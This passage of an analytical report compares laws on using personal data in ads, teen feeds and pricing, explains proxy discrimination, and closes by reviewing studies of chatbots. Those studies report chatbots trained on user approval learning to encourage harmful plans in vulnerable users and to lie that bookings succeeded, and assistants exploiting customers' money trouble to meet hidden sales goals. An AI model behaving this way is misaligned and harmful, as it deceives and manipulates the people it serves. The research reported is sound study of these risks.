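But the method blocks helpful uses along with harmful ones. Hales and Hawkins distinguish personalization based on what young people tell a service from that based on how they behave. Behavior-based personalization can trap a teenager in a run of harmful videos, but it can also lead her to a community she would not have known to search for. Under both laws, she would have to find that community through a search or a friend, or ask a parent to switch the recommendations back on. A parent's consent reopens all the closed inputs, including any that reveal the child's moods.

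New York's ban starts 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Her draft rules, published in September 2025, would apply the restrictions to users whose age a service has not established as well as to known minors. In California, a federal appeals court declined in September 2025 to block the feed rule, and Meta, Google and TikTok brought separate challenges two months later. The California law at first covers only users whom a company actually knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027 it requires companies to take reasonable steps to determine who is an adult, so closing most of the inputs to a feed will depend on collecting users' ages. The DSA's ad rule imposes no such duty, which protects privacy but leaves more children without the rule's protection.

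### Feeds for adults

Adults have much weaker protection. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. Users who never open the settings menu don't benefit from this option. The GDPR restricts special category data in feeds as it does elsewhere, but here explicit consent can lift the restriction.

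Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require an off switch for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The switch would change the service's design without limiting what user data its feed could use. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly out of concern that it would disrupt business models. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58 percent preferred that users opt in. These respondents chose to take part and already wanted new rules, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public wants.

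### What sellers use to set prices

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey, to explain how their products work. Its staff published their first findings in January 2025. The tools could draw on a shopper's precise location, demographic details, browsing history and past purchases. They could also use smaller traces, such as mouse movements on a page or items left in an online cart. The companies the staff studied had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops.

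Staff illustrated the findings with hypothetical cases because the companies' documents were confidential. One case was a cosmetics seller that aims promotions at people with particular skin types and tones. The findings are good evidence of what the tools can do, but they don't show how many shops charge people different prices for the same product, or how large the differences are.

Public evidence on pricing based on personal data is still limited. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which Target's app priced the same television at $499 or $599, depending on whether the phone was inside the store or in its parking lot. New York City's council cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. According to Smalley, in October 2026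 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set pay and prices.

American lawmakers have mostly ignored particular traits and instead forbidden the use of personal data in pricing, a practice they call *surveillance pricing*. This is partly because a list of traits would probably miss some vulnerabilities, such as a phone battery at 4 percent.

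### Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counted more than 100 state and federal bills on pricing based on personal data. Three states passed broad laws in 2026, and these differ so much that the same price could be legal in one state and illegal in another.

Maryland's law took effect on 1 October and covers food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and food delivery services. They may not use personal data, whether collected themselves or bought, to charge someone a higher price for food exempt from the state's sales tax. Connecticut's ban starts on 1 February 2027 and covers retailers of physical and digital goods, along with services that deliver restaurant and grocery orders. New Jersey's starts on 1 August 2027 and covers anyone who sells groceries, including cleaning products, paper goods, cosmetics and pet food.

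Suppose a supermarket's app infers that a shopper has a newborn and is too tired to compare prices. If the store adds 50 cents to her milk, it breaks all three laws once they are in force. If it adds $2 to her diapers, Connecticut and probably New Jersey forbid it, but Maryland's price rule doesn't apply because diapers are not food. None of the three laws forbids a taxi app from charging her more for the ride home from the hospital, though Connecticut would require the taxi company to display "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" unless she was paying the ordinary market price.

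New Jersey deals with inference most directly. Its definition of surveillance pricing includes data that a company has "derived, or inferred from other data", so an inference that a shopper has a newborn counts even if the shopper never mentioned a baby. A store that uses personal data to give a discount the law allows also needs the shopper's consent to use that data for anything else.

Maryland's law is the only one of the three with a separate rule on protected traits. The rule covers "protected class data", meaning information that, alone or combined with other information, "directly or by implication identifies a characteristic" that discrimination law protects. A record of a customer's halal purchases would probably qualify, because it implies her religion. Covered stores and delivery services may not use such data when offering, advertising or selling goods and services if the effect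 is to deny a customer an advantage that others get.

This rule combines a use ban with an effect ban. A store can keep the record and use it to stock more halal meat, but can't use it to leave the customer out of a sale. The rule applies only to large food stores and delivery services, but unlike the food pricing rule, it covers advertising and any consumer good they sell. It doesn't restrict the use of grief, debt or a flat battery as inputs.

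The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, supported bans on surveillance pricing in several states. EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) rates Connecticut's law above Maryland's for its scope and enforcement. It seems right about scope, since most of what people buy online is not food. But Connecticut's wide exceptions for discounts could undo much of the ban.

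### New York's two bills

A 2025 New York State law requires a business that sets a price using an algorithm and a customer's personal data to tell the customer so. A federal court rejected the National Retail Federation's free-speech challenge to that requirement. Disclosure doesn't forbid any input, and it relies on customers to shop elsewhere, which is hard for someone at an airport with a dying phone.

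In June 2026 the state's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace disclosure with a ban. According to *One Fair Price Act*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the bill covers all kinds of goods and services and defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device. It would also forbid businesses to collect, keep, buy or sell such data for surveillance pricing. The bill goes further than any other pricing measure described here in regulating how businesses acquire data as well as how they use it.

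The bill exempts insurers, some pricing and credit decisions based on creditworthiness, and prices that other laws require. It also excludes location data that a customer knowingly shares to calculate the cost of a trip or to measure local supply and demand. A ride-hailing company could therefore still raise fares for everyone outside a stadium after a concert, but could not charge a passenger more because their phone battery is almost empty.

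Governor Kathy Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by the start of December. On 1 December the state's Business Council was still urging her to veto it (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*). According to Smalley, supporters worry that Hochul could weaken the ban even if she signs the bill, because New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill as they sign it. If she signs the bill as it stands, it takes effect 180 days later.

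New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November to ban surveillance pricing online and in stores, whether the business relies on demographics, credit data, browsing or past purchases. Mayor Zohran Mamdani praised the bill, and EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* urged him to sign it. If he does nothing, the bill becomes law after 30 days. Seattle enacted a similar ban in October.

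### Europe's narrower rule on prices

EU law already requires online sellers to tell customers when software has personalized a price. Article 13 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would add a much narrower ban than those in the American laws. It would forbid traders to personalize prices by profiling, but only when the customer is a minor or vulnerable, the trader knows this with reasonable certainty, and the pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm.

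Meineck objects that traders could still charge people more because they look wealthy. Whether that is a fault depends on the reason for the ban. Bar-Gill's account of personalized pricing gives little reason to protect a rich customer who knows what she is buying. But privacy is a reason to protect her, because the trader has to profile her to learn that she is rich.

His other objection is harder to answer. A trader can still personalize prices for minors and vulnerable people if it doesn't know they belong to those groups. A model that raises the price whenever a customer returns to a page five times in one night may mostly affect anxious people, but the trader knows only that they returned five times. The American laws would cover this case regardless of anyone's state of mind. Article 13 does have the advantage of still allowing personalized discounts for most people.

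### Would shoppers lose their discounts?

Retailers' main argument against these laws is that they take away savings. The Business Council contends that New York's bill would curb personalized discounts as well as surcharges. If a shop can't use a customer's history to set her price, it can't send her a coupon for the coffee she has stopped buying.

Supporters answer that the laws exempt ordinary discounts. New York's bill allows loyalty programs and reduced prices for groups such as veterans, teachers and older people, if the shop publishes the conditions and gives the discount to everyone who meets them. The city's bill exempts similar offers, including student discounts and buy-one-get-one-free deals. Their answer holds for most familiar discounts but not for the coffee coupon. New York's bill does not protect a discount that depends on one customer's tracked behavior, and New Jersey requires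 public conditions and uniform terms. Maryland, however, allows promotional offers and temporary discounts to keep existing customers. Connecticut even lets a shop cut a price to win back a lapsed customer, if it prominently posts the discount and its terms.

Legislators have a good reason to be strict, because any surcharge can be rewritten as a discount. A shop that wants to charge most customers $7 and customers in a hurry $10 could set the price at $7 and add $3 for the hurried ones, which even Maryland's law forbids if the product is tax-exempt food. Or it could set the price at $10 and send everyone else a private $3 coupon. Everybody pays the same amounts as before, but nobody pays more than the listed price. A law that forbids only increases may therefore change little except how prices are described. Requiring discount conditions to be public makes this harder, because few shops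 would advertise that customers who seem to be in a hurry don't get the discount.

Some people lose from a strict rule. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra estimated how many in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They used an experiment in which the recruitment site ZipRecruiter randomly varied the price businesses paid to post job ads, and estimated from the results what each kind of customer would pay. Compared with the most profitable single price, personalized prices raised expected profit by 19 percent. More than 60 percent of customers gained because their price fell. The customers who lost tended to be those willing to pay more, and together they lost more than the others gained.

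These were businesses buying a service from one company, so the numbers may not carry over to families buying groceries. Still, some customers paid less under personalized prices, so Mamdani's remark that people only stand to lose from them is too strong. The system also cost customers more overall, which the retailers leave out when they talk of lost savings. A legislator who cares most about poor shoppers would also need to know whether those shoppers get the low prices. They often do if willingness to pay rises with income, but not if it rises with desperation.

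### The rules compared

Status is as of early December 2026. "Known" minors or vulnerable people means those whom the company knows to be such with reasonable certainty.

| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it protects | Main exceptions and limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 26(3) | Ads from profiling with special category data | All users of online platforms | Most small platforms; no exception for consent | In force |
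| DSA Article 28(2) | Ads from any profiling | Known minors on online platforms | Most small platforms; no duty to check age | In force |
| EU political advertising regulation | Targeting or delivering online political ads with personal data | Everyone | Data the person supplied, with explicit consent; never special category profiling | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act Article 12 | Ads from special category profiling, or from any profiling of minors | Everyone; known minors | Platforms stay under the DSA; no general ban on exploiting vulnerability | Proposed |
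| AI Act Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions from biometric data | People at work or in education | Medical and safety uses | In force |
| AI Act Article 5(1)(g) | Inferring race, beliefs, sexual orientation and some other traits from biometric data | Everyone | Some labeling of lawfully acquired data; health not listed | In force |
| Brazil's ECA Digital | Profiling and emotional analysis for commercial ads | Minors | Covers services aimed at minors or likely to attract them | In force |
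| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Ranking users' posts with data about the user | Minors | Follows, searches, settings; parent's consent | Starts 180 days after final rules |
| California SB 976 | Ranking users' posts with data about the user | Minors | Follows, searches, settings; parent's consent | Court declined to block feed rule in 2025; age checks due January 2027 |
| Maryland | Higher food prices from personal data; denying advantages through protected class data | Customers of large food stores and delivery services | Promotions, loyalty programs, costs, consent | In force |
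| Connecticut | Prices from personal data | Customers of retailers and delivery services | Posted discounts, including offers to win customers back; costs | Starts February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Grocery prices from personal data, including inferences | All grocery shoppers | Public discounts on uniform terms; opt-in loyalty programs; costs | Starts August 2027 |
| New York One Fair Price Act | Prices from personal data, and collecting data for that purpose | All consumers | Public discounts; insurance; some credit decisions; trip location | Awaiting governor |
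| New York City | Prices from personal data | Customers online and in stores | Transparent discounts and loyalty programs | Passed by council in November 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act Article 13 | Harmful personalized prices from profiling | Known minors and vulnerable people | No duty to find out who is vulnerable | Proposed |

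## Why does removing a trait leave its influence in place?

A gambling app can delete every record of who gambles compulsively and still send bonus offers to most of its compulsive gamblers, without anyone at the company intending it. The app uses past responses to predict who will deposit money after getting a bonus. Compulsive gamblers do so more often than other users, and they also differ in ways the app still records, such as the hours they play.

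### A gambling app without the trait

Suppose the app has 1,000 users and 100 of them gamble compulsively. A bonus message brings a deposit from 50 percent of the compulsive gamblers and 10 percent of the others. The app messages every user whose predicted chance of depositing is above 20 percent. If the trait is an input, the app messages all 100 compulsive gamblers and nobody else.

The company then deletes the trait from the training data and the live system. The app still records who plays after midnight, and 80 percent of the compulsive gamblers do, compared with 10 percent of the others.

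| | Compulsive gamblers | Others | Deposits if the app messaged them all | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play after midnight | 80 | 90 | 40 + 9 = 49 | 28.8% |
| Do not | 20 | 810 | 10 + 81 = 91 | 11.0% |

The retrained app messages the 170 late players, so it still reaches 80 percent of the compulsive gamblers. Compulsive gamblers are 10 percent of all users but 47 percent of those messaged. Deleting the trait removed 20 compulsive gamblers from the mailing and added 90 other people.

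In this example, a compulsive gambler who never plays late is as likely to respond as one who does. The hour helps the app only as a clue to the compulsion. If all its features are like this, its best prediction for any user is

predicted rate = 0.10 + 0.40 × P(compulsive, given the features)

A model trained only to predict deposits therefore ranks users by how likely they are to be compulsive gamblers. A cutoff at a 20 percent chance of depositing selects the same users as a cutoff at a 25 percent chance of compulsion.

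Playing after midnight added nothing to the model's predictions when the trait was included, but it adds almost 18 percentage points once the trait is removed. Statisticians call this *omitted variable bias*. When a model lacks a predictor, the features that correlate with it pick up part of its effect.

Deleting the midnight feature as well would solve the problem if the app recorded nothing else. Every user would get the same predicted rate of 14 percent, and the app would message nobody. But suppose it also records three habits: depositing again within an hour of a loss, raising stakes after a loss, and playing for three hours without a break. Each habit is found in 50 percent of compulsive gamblers and 20 percent of others, and within each group the habits are unrelated. A model with only one of these features would predict at most 18.7 percent, too low for a message, so an engineer who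 tested them one at a time would clear all three. A model with all three features predicts at least 22 percent for anyone who has at least two of the habits, so it messages half of the compulsive gamblers and about a tenth of the others.

### When will a system find proxies?

Some traits do lose their influence when they are removed. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a system will find proxies for a banned trait if the trait is "directly predictive", meaning that it helps predict the outcome in a way that no permitted data captures more directly. This is most likely when the trait causes the outcome, as some genes cause disease. It can also happen when the trait and the outcome are linked for reasons nobody can yet measure.

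Their example is a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have such a variant in their family. If the insurer already knew every applicant's genes, knowing who was a member would probably not improve its predictions of claims, so membership is a proxy for genes. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher price falls mostly on Black customers. Membership would be just as useful for predicting claims if the insurer knew everyone's race, as long as things like income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy.

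Other traits are useful only as a stand-in for something a company could measure. Suppose young men crash more only because they drive faster and brake later. A car insurer that recorded speed and braking would then gain nothing from also knowing a driver's sex. Men might still pay more on average because of how they drive. More data can reduce a system's reliance on traits like this.

Compulsive gambling is a much harder case, because the compulsion itself makes the bonus work. The same is probably true of many vulnerability traits. They count as vulnerabilities because they change how people respond to an offer, and a behavior-optimizing system predicts that response. Deleting the field may therefore be least effective for traits such as addiction and desperation for money, where the case against exploiting people is strongest.

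Prince and Schwarcz call the result "virtually inevitable", which is too strong for a system with little data. An app that knows only a user's phone model and favorite football team may learn almost nothing about addiction. But most feeds and ad platforms hold years of behavioral data, and Prince and Schwarcz suggest that even television habits, spending and location could stand in for a genetic test. A chatbot may be able to use a person's choice of words in a similar way.

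### A simulated mortgage lender

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis built a hypothetical mortgage lender to see how much information about a trait remains in realistic data after the trait is deleted. She used applications from 1990 that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had supplemented with a survey. The records cover about 3,000 applicants, with some 40 variables on their finances, credit history, loan and neighborhood, as well as their race, age and marital status.

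The records include who got a loan but not who repaid it, so Gillis simulated the defaults. She fitted a model of lenders' approval decisions without using race, then rescaled its results to match a published default rate for real mortgages. She used the resulting probability of default for each applicant to draw the simulated outcomes. She then trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers and used it to score another 2,000. The hypothetical lender would charge riskier borrowers more.

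The random forest never received race, but it still predicted higher risk for minority borrowers than for white ones. Gillis then removed the ten variables that correlated most with race. The gap between the two groups' median predicted risks narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing occurred because the model had fewer variables to tell people apart, which pushed everyone's predictions closer together.

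She also tested directly whether the other variables reveal a missing trait. They predicted whether an applicant was older than the local median with a score of 0.84, and whether the applicant was married with a score of 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.9 means that, given a random married applicant and a random unmarried one, the model would pick out the married one nine times in ten. Together, the mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black better than ZIP code did, even though ZIP code is the textbook proxy for race.

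The tests on age and marital status are firmer evidence than the racial gap, because only the gap depends on the simulated defaults. Those defaults come from the decisions of lenders in 1990, who may have discriminated. The gap alone also doesn't show that the model was using race, since it could reflect differences in income and debt that would matter to a lender whatever the borrower's race. And although a model could infer who is married, it may not have used that to predict default. Still, these were mostly traditional lending data, and Gillis expects that lenders with shopping or phone records could recover traits more accurately.

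### Facebook's audience tool

A change to Facebook's ad tools provided a test on a working system. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people, such as past customers, and found other users who resembled them. After the 2019 settlement over discriminatory ads, Facebook built a version for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences, that excluded demographic inputs such as age and sex.

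Piotr Sapiezynski, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues compared the two versions in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022). They made lists deliberately skewed by sex, age, race or political leaning, gave the same lists to both versions, and ran ads to the resulting audiences. The audiences from both versions were skewed in the same direction as the lists, even though one version had the features removed.

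Prince and Schwarcz's condition helps explain this. The tool looked for people like those on the list. If nearly everyone on a list is a woman, being a woman is one of the best predictors of belonging on it, so any data that distinguish women from men help the tool find matches. The researchers chose strongly skewed lists, and an ordinary shop's customer list might produce a milder effect. But a trucking company's list of current drivers would be about as skewed as theirs. Meta agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences in its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department.

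### When deletion hurts the group

Deleting a trait can also widen the gap between groups. Gillis shows this in a simulation that does not use the mortgage data. In it, a lender wants to know applicants' ability, because able people earn more and default less, but it can see only whether they went to college. Ability is the same across races, but colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so not having gone to college is weaker evidence of low ability for them than for white applicants. A model that excludes race can't account for this difference.

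An invented example with 900 white and 100 minority applicants shows the size of the effect. Half of each group has high ability and a 5 percent risk of default, and the other half has a 15 percent risk, so the true average is 10 percent in both groups. All the high-ability white applicants went to college, but only half of the high-ability minority applicants did, and no low-ability applicants did. A model that uses only college attendance predicts an average risk of 9.8 percent for white applicants and 12.1 percent for minority applicants. A model that also uses race predicts 10 percent for both. The credit models that refused too many women when they could not use sex had a similar fault.

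Gillis argues that nobody can tell in advance whether deleting a trait will narrow or widen the gap. She doesn't conclude that adding race always helps, since adding a trait that is itself closely related to the outcome will probably widen the gap.

A related problem arises in systems that learn by trial, such as a *multi-armed bandit*, which tries several options and shows those that get more clicks more often. Rombach, Liberali and Li argue in *Ethical Bandits* (2025) that if such a system has only a few places to fill, banning sensitive data can make it neglect minorities.

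Suppose a news site must choose between two stories for the top of its front page. Eighty percent of readers click on story A 10 percent of the time and on story B 2 percent of the time. The other 20 percent have the opposite tastes. Overall, story A gets clicks 8.4 percent of the time and story B 3.6 percent. A bandit algorithm that can't tell the groups apart will eventually show story A to nearly everyone. Readers in the smaller group will then click 2 percent of the time, though they would have clicked on story B 10 percent of the time. More data won't correct this, because it only strengthens the evidence that story A is the better choice overall.

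Rombach and colleagues study the problem using click records from Yahoo. They propose weighting the options to protect smaller groups without revealing anyone's group to the system. The GDPR does not class age or gender as special category data, so companies have more freedom to use them than the paper suggests when it treats them as off limits.

The argument also assumes that other data reveal little about who belongs to the minority. If reading history shows who does, a bandit that uses it can show each reader the right story, and the ban does minority readers very little harm. The ban therefore harms them when it stops the system from identifying them, because the system then treats them like the average reader. In the gambling example, compulsive gamblers benefit from being treated like the average user, who gets no bonus message, so they are harmed when the system can still identify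 them after the trait is deleted.

### What counts as a proxy?

A law could ban proxies as well as the trait, but it would need to define "proxy". *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares definitions from computer science and law and concludes that none is clearly the right one. The three main approaches are statistical, causal and intentional, and whether the gambling app's midnight feature counts as a proxy depends on which one is used.

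In the simplest statistical definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with the trait. The midnight feature qualifies, because 47 percent of late players gamble compulsively, against about 2 percent of the rest. But by the same definition it is probably also a proxy for working night shifts and for having a newborn. Tschantz points out that almost any two interesting facts about people correlate at least weakly. His example is a genetic test for sickle cell disease, whose results correlate with race. It would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict the disease.

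Under a causal definition by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, a feature is a proxy for a trait only if the trait is among its causes. Whether the midnight feature is a proxy then depends on why people play late. It is a proxy if the compulsion keeps them awake, but not if night work makes people more likely both to play late and to gamble compulsively. The app would message the same 170 users in either case, and its records could not be used to tell which explanation is true. Tschantz doubts that this definition captures what people mean by a proxy. An employer who wants to avoid high healthcare costs might ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. The question works as a proxy for those costs even though neither the willingness nor the costs cause the other, since both depend on health.

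Under the intentional definition, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it to reach people with the trait. The midnight feature is not a proxy, because a training program picked it while predicting deposits. It would become one if a manager picked it to find addicts, even if the same people got the same messages. American constitutional law and the 2026 US credit rule both take this approach. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favored veterans, almost 98 percent of whom were men, for state jobs. It upheld the law because legislators had not passed it to exclude women.

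Prince and Schwarcz ask instead why the feature is useful. By their test, the midnight feature is a proxy because it would be useless to the app if the app already had data on who was compulsive. Hellman (2025) objects in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that this test misses a familiar case. A lender's software may turn down borrowers by ZIP code and so exclude many Black and Latino applicants. ZIP codes would still help predict repayment if the software had data on everyone's race, because they also reflect income and wealth, so they would not count as a proxy for race under the test.

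Hellman also discusses a historical definition, under which a feature is a proxy if past injustice explains its link to the trait. This definition covers the ZIP codes but not the Facebook group in the BRCA example, and presumably not the midnight feature either.

Hellman argues that people who ask whether something is a proxy for a trait usually want to know whether the law should treat it as if it were the trait. The answer depends partly on why the law protects the trait. In her view, race and sex are special because treating people differently on these grounds is more likely to demean them. A bonus for late-night players demeans nobody, so on that view the midnight feature is probably not a proxy.

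But the main reason to forbid compulsive gambling as an input is that the offers exploit people who find it hard to stop. By that reasoning, using the midnight feature does nearly the same harm as using the trait, so a rule should treat the two alike when the app chooses who gets a bonus. Hellman's method therefore seems more useful for drafting a ban than any single definition, because the app would pass a test of intent, while a test of correlation would rule out almost every feature it has.

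### What deletion can still do

Deleting a trait still makes deliberate targeting harder. If the app has no field for compulsive gambling, a marketing manager can't look up addicts and send them offers. Facebook removed a similar shortcut when it stopped letting advertisers use "ethnic affinity" to exclude people from housing ads. Prince and Schwarcz accept that withholding a trait and its obvious proxies may prevent intentional discrimination, even though software can still find less obvious proxies.

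Deletion is also easy to check. A loan officer who has met an applicant can't forget her race, and it is hard to prove whether her race affected the decision. With software, as Gillis notes, a company can guarantee that the trait is not used as an input, and a regulator can confirm this if the company documents the inputs.

A manager can still deliberately choose a proxy for a trait that has been removed. When laws stopped American banks and insurers from considering race, many refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods instead, a practice known as redlining. A ban on deliberate targeting therefore has to cover such proxies. Removing the trait from the data still helps, because a manager who has to build a substitute may leave evidence of intent in code and emails.

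Deleting a trait can also hide the harm. The gambling company can calculate that 47 percent of its messages go to compulsive gamblers only if it knows who they are. After deleting the trait, it can truthfully say that it doesn't use addiction data, but it has no easy way to find out that its messages still reach most of its addicts. Gillis mainly objects to this kind of false reassurance, and she wants regulators to test the prices a lender's model produces as well as read its list of inputs. For the gambling app, as for Meta's housing ads, such a test requires a record or estimate of the trait, kept away from the model that chooses the bonuses.

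## Do chatbots find users' weak points without being told?

The gambling app's engineers could delete its field for compulsive gambling. A chatbot built on a language model has no such field, because it takes in text, and any sentence can reveal something about the person who wrote it.

Chatbots in late 2025 often missed what users revealed in passing, but developers could train them to miss less. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains simulated chats for 1,000 invented users, who mostly don't state their preferences. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions what she eats. OpenAI's models up to GPT-5 gave the answer that suited the user only 37 to 48 percent of the time. A far smaller model reached 53 percent after training on such chats.

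Stored memory can also supply a chatbot with a user's traits. ChatGPT saves notes about a user and uses them in later, unrelated chats. Users can delete a saved note, but ChatGPT also uses past chats directly, and OpenAI's help pages have not explained how it chooses what to use from them.

Even if a chatbot has no memory, the conversation affects the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The overall pattern of activations may differ when a user writes like a child, though no activation is labeled "child" or "in debt". An engineer who wants to exclude a trait has to find that pattern first.

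### Do the answers change?

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, answers differently once it has inferred a user's politics. They invented a Republican and a Democrat and gave ChatGPT each one's views on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party. They entered these views either as saved memories or in custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects.

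Asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT included finishing physical barriers on the border for the Republican with custom instructions, and clean energy for the Democrat. The Republican had stated four opinions but had never mentioned immigration, so ChatGPT had inferred a fifth. But its choice of news stories did not follow the user's politics, and its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone. The researchers collected only one answer to most questions in each setup, and ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so chance may explain some of the differences.

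Yan, Wu and Le (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. GPT-4o wrote matched pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained cues to the user's group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and the other had neutral phrases in their place. Neither stated the user's race, sex or age, and both ended by asking for five movie recommendations. There were 50 pairs for each of nine groups, such as Black users, women and children.

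For each pair, they measured how much the cues changed the model's activations:

signal = size of (activations with cues − activations without cues) / size of activations for the movie request alone

The researchers took the measurement at the end of the movie request, in the layers of the model through which the cues affected the answer. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues suggesting a white user changed none. Where recommendations changed, pairs with a larger signal tended to show a larger change. The correlation reached 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation, for cues suggesting an Asian user in Llama-3-8B.

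To test whether the signal causes the change or only correlates with it, the researchers removed the part of the activations that a given cue usually adds in three of the models. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race signal lowered the share of race-associated movies by 9 to 13 percentage points, while removing a random signal made almost no difference.

They also tried telling the models to ignore demographics. In Qwen3-8B, removing the signal moved the recommendations away from those the cue had produced 2.5 to 9.2 times as far as the instruction did. In Mistral-7B, the instruction moved the recommendations slightly towards those the cue had produced in three of six tests. Removing the signal lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by at most 2.8 points.

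Removing the influence of one trait without affecting another was much harder. In 18 tests on conversations with two kinds of cue, content associated with the targeted trait fell significantly in seven. Content associated with the other trait stayed the same in only three of those seven. In Mistral-7B, the researchers could remove the influence of gender and leave that of race. In Qwen3-8B, content associated with race and age fell together.

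Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first work out who the user is. A model may recommend certain movies after a conversation that mentions Kwanzaa just because of the topic. Target's coupon-only model raises the same difficulty, since it could pick out pregnant shoppers without labeling anyone pregnant. Anyone writing an inference ban would have to decide whether a pattern of activations counts as an inference. The researchers also point out that some of these changes are useful, since a child should get age-appropriate recommendations.

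### Training a chatbot on thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to earn approval from users, some of whom approve of bad advice.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each reply with a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. In another, they asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

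At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence, and the booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers then split the therapy users into two groups. Most were independent and gave a thumbs up to sensible advice. The rest were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and gave a thumbs up to encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the second group, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

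Being rare does not protect these users. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 20 of them reward encouragement while the other 980 reward discouragement. A chatbot that discourages everyone gets 980 thumbs up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that can distinguish the two groups gets all 1,000. Nobody has to tell it to look for vulnerable people, because distinguishing the groups is the only way to get the last 20 thumbs up without losing the other 980.

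The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of their trips. The chatbot trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests did not contain the cues that set off its bad behavior.

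When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers. Even so, a rule based on intent, such as the 2026 US credit rule, would be hard to apply here, because the developer wanted satisfied users and the chatbot's written reasoning was about helping them.

This early result came from a simulation in which the users were software, and the text the chatbot received about each one implied whether he was gullible or independent. Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on this particular difference, so other cues that separate the two groups can also produce it. They found that training on feedback caused similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, but these too date from 2024. Real users may also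 penalize bad advice later, when they see its results.

### Selling to a customer who is short of money

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues tested newer models without training them. They set the models up as customer service assistants for invented companies and gave some of them a sales goal in the hidden instructions that a business writes for its chatbot.

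In one example, an airline customer can take either a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. She tells the assistant that she is very short of money and asks which to choose. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models across 540 such decisions. In each case they first found out which option the model would recommend by itself, then made the other option the goal. Each customer disclosed distress, money trouble, little knowledge of the subject or having nobody to ask. A matching customer said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Two other language models judged whether each reply used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option. The targeting effect is then

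(rise in such replies to vulnerable customers once there is a goal) − (the same rise for matching customers)

Subtracting the second figure removes ordinary sales pressure that the assistant would put on anyone.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open models, the targeting effect was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. For the newest Gemini model in the test, the effects were 21.6 and 19.4 points. Whether customers had anybody to ask made no difference, and the open models used customers' lack of knowledge against them slightly less often than they used the knowledge of matching customers.

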